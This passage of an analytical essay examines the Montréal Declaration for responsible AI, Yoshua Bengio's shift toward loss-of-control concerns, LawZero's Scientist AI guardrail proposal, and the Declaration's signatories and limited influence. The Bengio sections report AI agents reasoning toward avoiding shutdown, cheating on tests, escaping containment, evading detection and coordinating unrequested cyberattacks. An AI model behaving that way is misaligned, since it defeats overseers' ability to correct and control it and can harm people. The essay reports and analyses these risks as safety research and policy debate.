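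Members of the public had also raised the worry with the Montréal organisers. One respondent to the online form wrote that if people gave machines control and stopped monitoring them, eventually no one alive would remember how to manage human affairs. Others feared that an AI capable of well-being might put its own welfare above the tasks people had given it. Respondents also listed research on a "super-AI" among the fields in which they wanted institutional control. Gibert recorded all this and sat on the drafting committee, so ignorance of the idea can't explain the omission.

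### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio's own case for the Declaration in 2018 also left out the risk of losing control of AI. In his article *The Montréal Declaration*, which Robohub republished from The Conversation on 9 December, Bengio (2018) named lethal autonomous weapons as the issue that had concerned him from the beginning. He wrote that such weapons don't understand the moral context and could destabilise the world order. He also worried about lost jobs, and about police software that sends more officers to a district, where they record more crime and so strengthen the software's bias. He proposed new rules and laws, and a form of guaranteed income.

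In 2023 he joined many other researchers in warning the public about powerful AI systems. He then wrote *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who takes the risks seriously. It recommends multiplying uncertain probabilities and averaging the product over a range of values, perhaps from a poll of experts. This method would handle disagreement about the virus program differently from article 8.2. If half the experts put the chance of a million deaths at 0.2% and the other half at zero, the average is still 0.1% and the expected toll still 1,000.

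Bengio explained his change of mind in an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. ChatGPT made him realise that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues expected. He had already read books on AI safety and knew some of the arguments, but he took them seriously only when he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He describes his motive as love, not fear. Of these reasons, only the speed of progress is also a reason for other people to reconsider the arguments.

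*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio's fullest recent account of the argument, starts with how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals, so it picks up patterns that carry those goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to make behaviour they judge good more likely. They use it to teach the model to reason, to act in the outside world and to please human raters. The result is a system that searches for actions likely to achieve its goals, and larger models with longer training search better.

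Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it stays in operation, learns about the world and gains control over its circumstances. Bengio and others call these instrumental goals. For example, an agent that books flights has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because it can't book flights once it is off. Several agents with overlapping goals also have reason to communicate and cooperate. Bengio concludes that as capabilities grow, such misbehaviour could become more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. The 2018 Declaration's glossary describes reinforcement learning as the technique that let AI beat humans at Go, without mentioning any risk.

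One serious objection to Bengio's argument is that it treats software as if it had desires. Bengio replies that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight. His argument concerns only observable outputs and the training that produced them, so it doesn't require the software to be conscious. He adds that the wording is not meant to relieve developers of accountability, which agrees with article 9.1.

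The reply rebuts the charge of anthropomorphism, since a chess program can trap a queen without having desires. But it doesn't show how consistently today's systems pursue a goal from one task to the next. An agent that cheats on a programming test may have learned only that passing tests brings rewards, and the claim that this will lead to a general pursuit of control is a forecast. Bengio calls his explanations hypotheses. An agent can still be dangerous without a general tendency to seek control. Bengio describes recent incidents in which operators lost control of agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had requested.

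### Scientist AI

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which experts from many countries review research on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues cite it for the growing evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in AI systems. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that researches technical solutions, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In his announcement, quoted in Fortune (2025), he said he hoped to reduce dangers including algorithmic bias and intentional misuse as well as loss of human control. The governments of Canada and Germany have since given LawZero CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

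LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data separate facts from claims. If a company claims in a brochure that a drug is safe, the data include this only as the company's claim, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the drug is safe. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world after it answers. Flattery would therefore earn it no reward, whereas a chatbot can learn to flatter raters who reward pleasing replies.

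Other AI agents could then use the Predictor as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Predictor estimates how much the action would raise the chance of a specific harm, measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose an agent is about to install a software patch that would raise the probability of a serious accident from 0.001% to 0.1%. The log-odds would rise from about −11.5 to −6.9, an increase of 4.6. If the designers set the maximum increase at 2, the guardrail would block the patch, even though an accident would still be very unlikely. Article 8.2 has no comparable test for a large increase in a small risk.

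A Predictor might itself turn dangerous, for instance by giving false answers that make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that training uses fixed data and so cannot reward such steering. They also prove a bound, under stated assumptions:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The argument's weakness is that the real values have not been measured. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because a harmful plan needs many coordinated wrong answers and nothing in training rewards them. They also specify what the step that separates facts from claims must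 achieve, but do not supply a finished algorithm for it.

The proof doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor, such as a terrorist using it to develop a virus, or the safety of agents built on top of it. Scientist AI would therefore supplement rules like the prudence articles rather than replace them. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise presents it as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls.

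### Bengio's position in 2026

Bengio's tone has become more urgent. In September, *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) described recent cybersecurity incidents as a preview of losing control of AI, and a week later he told the news agency AFP that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. But in his speech to the Security Council, he was confident that people can build AI that demonstrably stays under their control. The demands in that speech overlap with the Declaration to a surprising extent.

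| Bengio at the Security Council, 2026 | Closest match in the Declaration, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Prevent catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists | 8.1 and 8.2, on dual use and restricted access |
| Prevent the concentration of power | 6.2 and 7.6, on domination and monopolies |
| Prevent loss of control of AI | none; 5.7 covers verification |
| Developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy | 8.3, on tests before a system goes on the market |
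| Developers report all security incidents, under a common definition | 5.4 and 8.5, on reporting errors and flaws |
| Governments license frontier AI | none |

Bengio also kept his belief in public participation. He told the Council that everyone should make the decisions that affect everyone, which is close to the reasoning behind the citizen workshops.

Besides loss of control itself, the largest change since the Declaration is the demand for proof of safety before training. Article 8.3 applies only when a company is about to put a system on the market, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before the article applied. If agents can escape during their assigned tasks, as Bengio reports, a test just before sale comes too late. The Declaration allows for such changes, since it describes itself as an open guidance document to be revised as knowledge and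 techniques evolve.

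## What influence has it had, and does it agree with other AI ethics documents?

The Declaration has led to guides, questionnaires and internal charters, mostly in Québec and often with help from the people who wrote it. There is little evidence that it has changed how its signatories build or use AI. It shares most of its themes with other AI ethics documents, which makes its influence hard to measure, because lawmakers who later wrote a law on privacy or fairness could have taken the idea from dozens of other texts.

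### Who signed

By May 2026, 306 organisations had signed the declaration, according to its list *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*. Copies of the list from 2024 and 2025 have 277, so the number is growing slowly. The signatories include the City of Montréal, National Research Council Canada, McGill University, Mila and two Québec regulators, the Commission d'accès à l'information (privacy) and the Autorité des marchés financiers (finance). The signatories highlighted on the declaration's website include no company that builds the most capable AI systems.

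The total is approximate, as one firm seems to appear twice, as "Prologue.AI" and "Prologue AI". The list also classes the Liberal Party of Québec as a government institution and includes the Munich embassy of Užupis, an artists' district of Vilnius that calls itself a republic. Of the first 25 organisations listed, 18 are Canadian and 12 are private companies.

Signing the Declaration adds no duties. Its articles on opening code to public authorities and reporting errors apply to signatories and non-signatories alike. The Declaration sets up no body to check compliance and no penalties for breaches, and a regulator that signs gains no new powers. Dilhac told the Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the text simply lists principles that AI developers should commit to respecting.

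### What changed inside organisations

Bretel (2023) studied the Declaration's real effect in *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*. He contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations in autumn 2023 and interviewed roughly ten of them. The study isn't independent, because Dilhac was one of its three supervising professors and the Université de Montréal helped to fund it. The organisations that agreed to an interview are also probably the ones that take the Declaration most seriously.

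Some signatories told Bretel that they had become more concerned with ethics after harassment, plagiarism, identity theft or a bereavement. Many had little to do with computing and treated the Declaration as a general code of ethics. When he asked how they put the responsibility principle into practice, their answers had little in common. In one company, the engineers leave responsibility to an ethicist, who supervised the project from design to sale. This may conflict with the principle, since people who can pass responsibility to a colleague have less reason to think about harm themselves. A firm whose software may run in robots and self-driving cars accepts a small share of the responsibility. A respondent from the social economy understood the principle as democratic governance, with one vote per person.

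Bretel found that responsibility received more attention than any other principle, but his interviews were about responsibility, so this is weak evidence of what signatories care about. None of the answers he quotes describes a product that an organisation changed or dropped because of the Declaration.

Antoine Congost of IVADO, who used to work on spreading and applying the Declaration, was more direct at an industry meeting in June 2024. According to his summary in *Action IA* (2024), few signatories report any change in their organisation, and some people see ethics as a brake on competitiveness. This admission is credible because he has no obvious reason to play down the results of his own former project. He also counts it as a success that the Declaration improves signatories' reputations and helps them attract staff, funding and partners. But if signing alone brings these benefits,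 organisations have a reason to sign whether or not they intend to change anything.

One company discussed at the same meeting, EmoScienS, did use the principles. Co-founded in 2019 by the psychoeducation professor Pierrich Plusquellec, it makes software that tracks people's facial expressions while they work or play at a screen and shows them which emotions they are expressing. Such software is sensitive under article 3.2, which strictly protects emotions from harmful uses of AI. Plusquellec explains that his team drew on the Declaration early in the design. The company stores no images, users choose when to turn the software on, and only they can see their results, so employers can't use it to monitor employees' emotions.

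An outsider could verify these specific choices, but Plusquellec is describing his own company, and he also directs Obvia's work with industry. Vincent Gautrais, one of the Declaration's drafters, helped the company for two years with an analysis of its effects on data protection, and few start-ups have a drafter to advise them.

### A small network

Much of the other documented use also involves the drafters. The AMF published recommendations on AI in finance with Algora Lab, Dilhac's research group. Catherine Régis, a law professor on the drafting committee, co-wrote a model code of ethics for health professionals who use AI, which Montréal Declaration's *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities* lists among the project's news. Lyse Langlois, who also sat on the committee, heads Obvia, which published the questionnaire for development teams. The online guide for health entrepreneurs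 that the CHUM, a Montréal teaching hospital, built around the principles may be an exception. The drafters' own projects show that they have kept working on the Declaration, but are poor evidence that it persuaded anyone else.

Claims about the Declaration's influence abroad need the same caution. Congost credits its scientific team with contributing to standards at the OECD and UNESCO. Bengio became co-chair of the responsible AI group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative of governments, according to Newswire.ca's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent*. Régis held the same post in 2022 (GPAI, 2022). The drafters may have brought the Declaration's ideas to these bodies, but Bengio's fame as a computer scientist would explain his appointment as well as his work on the Declaration does.

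A citation is even weaker evidence of influence. Nantel (2025), in *Participation publique dans les projets d'IA et de numérique*, presents the Declaration as an example of public participation alongside a permanent council on digital technology in Rennes, France, whose thirty members are chosen by lot. Nantel traces the council to a recommendation from a 2021 public consultation on 5G, not to the Declaration.

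### The 2018 recommendations

Along with the principles, the project made 35 policy recommendations, by Dilhac's count. The Montréal Declaration's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018) groups them under four themes: algorithmic governance, digital literacy, digital inclusion and ecological sustainability.

Governments have done the most on the first. By 2023 the Canadian government had a tool for assessing the impact of algorithms and a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI. Both address the same problem as the recommendations. Bretel lists them among his references but doesn't link them to the Declaration in his report. Companies are as free to ignore the voluntary code as they are to ignore the Declaration. In June 2024 Congost still thought that regulation, certification and other incentives were too rare or too weak.

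The visible follow-up on the next two themes is small and comes largely from the university. In 2025 Abrassart and Marie Martel, another member of the drafting committee, spoke at an Obvia webinar on discussing AI and its environmental costs in public libraries. The webinar continues the work on literacy and touches on ecology. On inclusion, the Montréal Declaration website reports a grant of $13,276 for HAND-AI, a project to improve access to AI for people with disabilities. Neither is a public programme adopted by a government.

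### How researchers count principles

A convergence study tests whether ethics documents agree. Researchers select the documents, label every passage that expresses a principle, group the labels into themes and count how many documents contain each theme.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 AI ethics documents. They found 27 through web pages that collect such guidelines, 28 through Google searches and 17 by following references, and added 12 more that they came across up to April 2019. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to the texts, and 1,180 of them concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those 1,180 labels into eleven themes. The table matches the Declaration's principles to the closest themes.

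| Principle in the Declaration | Closest theme in Jobin and colleagues | Documents with that theme, out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic participation | transparency | 73 |
| Equity | justice and fairness | 68 |
| Diversity | justice and fairness | 68 |
| Prudence | non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy and intimacy | privacy | 47 |
| Well-being | beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
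| Autonomy | freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Sustainable development | sustainability | 14 |
| Solidarity | solidarity | 6 |

Solidarity is the rarest of the eleven themes, followed by dignity, which 13 documents mention, and then sustainability. Most other documents omit solidarity and sustainability, but the Declaration gives each its own principle. It agrees with most of them on familiar subjects such as fairness and privacy. It has no separate principle for dignity, or for trust, which appears in 28 documents.

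The Declaration is one of the 84 documents, but Jobin and colleagues apparently coded the preliminary version. They visited the website in February 2019 but date the document 3 November 2017, and they quote "all sentient creatures" where the final English text has "sentient beings". Montréal isn't among the six documents they cite on solidarity, which fits the draft because it had no solidarity value. The final text does have one, so coding it would have raised the count to seven.

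*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) must also have used the draft, because it appeared on 26 November 2018, eight days before the final text. It combines the Montréal document with the Asilomar principles and others into five principles, which *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) also defends. Four come from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The fifth is explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is accountable for it.

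According to *Seen but overlooked*, a paper on animals in AI ethics, this synthesis reduced 47 principles to five, placing solidarity under justice and environmental sustainability under beneficence. Coding the final text would probably not have changed the result much, because the two principles that make Montréal unusual would have been merged into broader ones.

The number of principles depends partly on how drafters group ideas under headings. Some critics argue that, at least in medicine, the four older principles already cover explicability, but *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* disputes this. Montréal's drafters put explanations under democratic participation, so a study that counted only headings would miss them.

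### Double counting and missing countries

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites two more studies of this kind, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* and Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues' review of 200 guidelines. Many of the documents are not independent of one another, so a larger sample is not necessarily better evidence of agreement.

The sample of 84 includes three annual reports from the AI Now Institute and two versions of the same guidelines from the engineers' association IEEE. It also includes *AI4People*, which had already summarised the Montréal draft, so the review counts the draft's ideas twice. Effy Vayena co-wrote both *AI4People* and the review. Part 2 of the Montréal Declaration report, in turn, compares seven sets of ethical guidelines. Because these groups read each other's work, they may agree simply because they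 adopted the same list.

The sample also leans towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents (40%), and no African or South American country has one of its own. Jobin and colleagues could read only English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so they would have missed a guideline that existed only in Chinese. They acknowledge both limits. Their counts are good evidence of what Western institutions and companies were writing around 2018, but much weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus.

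### Same word, different demand

Even within this group, two documents that contradict each other can be counted as agreeing because they share a theme. Responsibility, for example, appears in 60 documents. Jobin and colleagues cite one of them, from the British software company Sage, for the idea that AI should be accountable in a human-like way. Article 9.1 of the Declaration states the opposite, that only human beings can be responsible.

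AI ethics documents also differ on who should benefit under the principle of beneficence. Private companies tend to mean customers, OpenAI's charter refers to humanity, and the Montréal draft includes all sentient creatures.

The count of 73 documents for transparency overstates agreement with the Declaration, because only a few of them connect transparency with participation or democracy, which is the point of the Montréal principle. Of the 14 documents counted under sustainability, some discuss energy and ecosystems, but one from a software industry association calls for AI whose insights stay valid over time. The Declaration's demand for strong environmental sustainability is therefore rarer than that count suggests.

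Dilhac told the parliamentary committee that no other document contains the solidarity principle. This is literally wrong, because Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in six documents, but it is closer to the truth about the principle's content. Most of what they found concerns jobs and the sharing of gains. The South Korean government and UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, call for a strong social safety net, which the Declaration would treat mainly as a matter of equity. The Declaration's solidarity principle deals largely with human relationships, such as those between patients and staff.

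### Can similarity show influence?

Congost says that new regulations take up most of the Declaration's concepts. The counts make it possible to estimate how much this proves. Suppose that a reader sees a 10% chance that the Declaration influenced a certain law, and then finds one of its themes in that law. Assume that a law under its influence would be certain to contain the theme. If b is the share of other texts that contain it anyway, Bayes' rule gives

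probability of influence = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9b)

The figures from Jobin and colleagues give a rough estimate of b, the chance that a document would include a principle without Montréal's influence, because most of the documents they reviewed predate the final Declaration. For privacy, b is 47/84, so finding the principle in a document raises the probability of influence only from 10% to 17%. For solidarity, b is 6/84, and the probability rises to 61%. The starting figure of 10% is invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on it. In later laws, unusual demands such as the right to disconnect at regular intervals would therefore be much better evidence of Montréal's influence than privacy or fairness.

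Even a rare theme such as solidarity can have a source other than the Declaration. In March 2018, nine months before the Declaration, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, warned that data practices focused on individuals could undermine solidarity. Both European lawmakers and the drafters in Montréal could have taken the idea from that warning.

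### Are principles enough?

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) examines both whether the documents agree and whether developers act on them. Mittelstadt's objection concerns the second question. He argues that AI development lacks a common aim, a duty like the doctor's duty to patients, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal or professional accountability. Agreement on principles may therefore hide the fact that nobody has to follow them.

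Signatories told the Declaration's team that they needed more training and tools to apply the principles, some of which they found too theoretical. The Declaration also has no equivalent of a medical board that can stop a doctor from practising.

The best reply to Mittelstadt is that the drafters never meant the principles to work alone. Dilhac presented them to the committee as a basis for standards and laws, and compared the Declaration with the Declaration of Helsinki, the ethical principles for medical research on human beings, which isn't binding either. But the comparison also supports Mittelstadt's argument. Helsinki has force in practice because ethics committees can refuse to approve a study and journals can refuse to publish it, whereas AI developers rarely need such approval.

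One of Bretel's respondents gave another reason to start with principles: law is strong but slow, and ethical principles can be in place sooner. The respondent also observed that ethicists now regulate new technologies for longer and longer, because organisations find this cheaper and more flexible. Ethical regulation meant to be temporary can therefore become a way to delay legislation. Jobin and colleagues mention the suspicion that companies publish ethical guidelines for this purpose.

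Andréane Sabourin Laflamme, a philosophy teacher who spoke at the June 2024 meeting, accepts that the hundreds of existing charters have had limited effects. She argues that ethics will still be necessary once good laws exist, because a technology can be legal without being desirable. For example, even if the law let the company EmoScienS store images of users who consented, its founders would still have to decide whether to do so. This is a convincing case for keeping principles, but it applies to people who already want to act well.

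For the others, Mittelstadt is right, and Bengio, the Declaration's best-known champion, seems to agree. He wanted new laws as early as 2018, and by 2026 he was asking governments to require developers of the most capable systems to be licensed and insured, whether or not they had signed any voluntary commitments.
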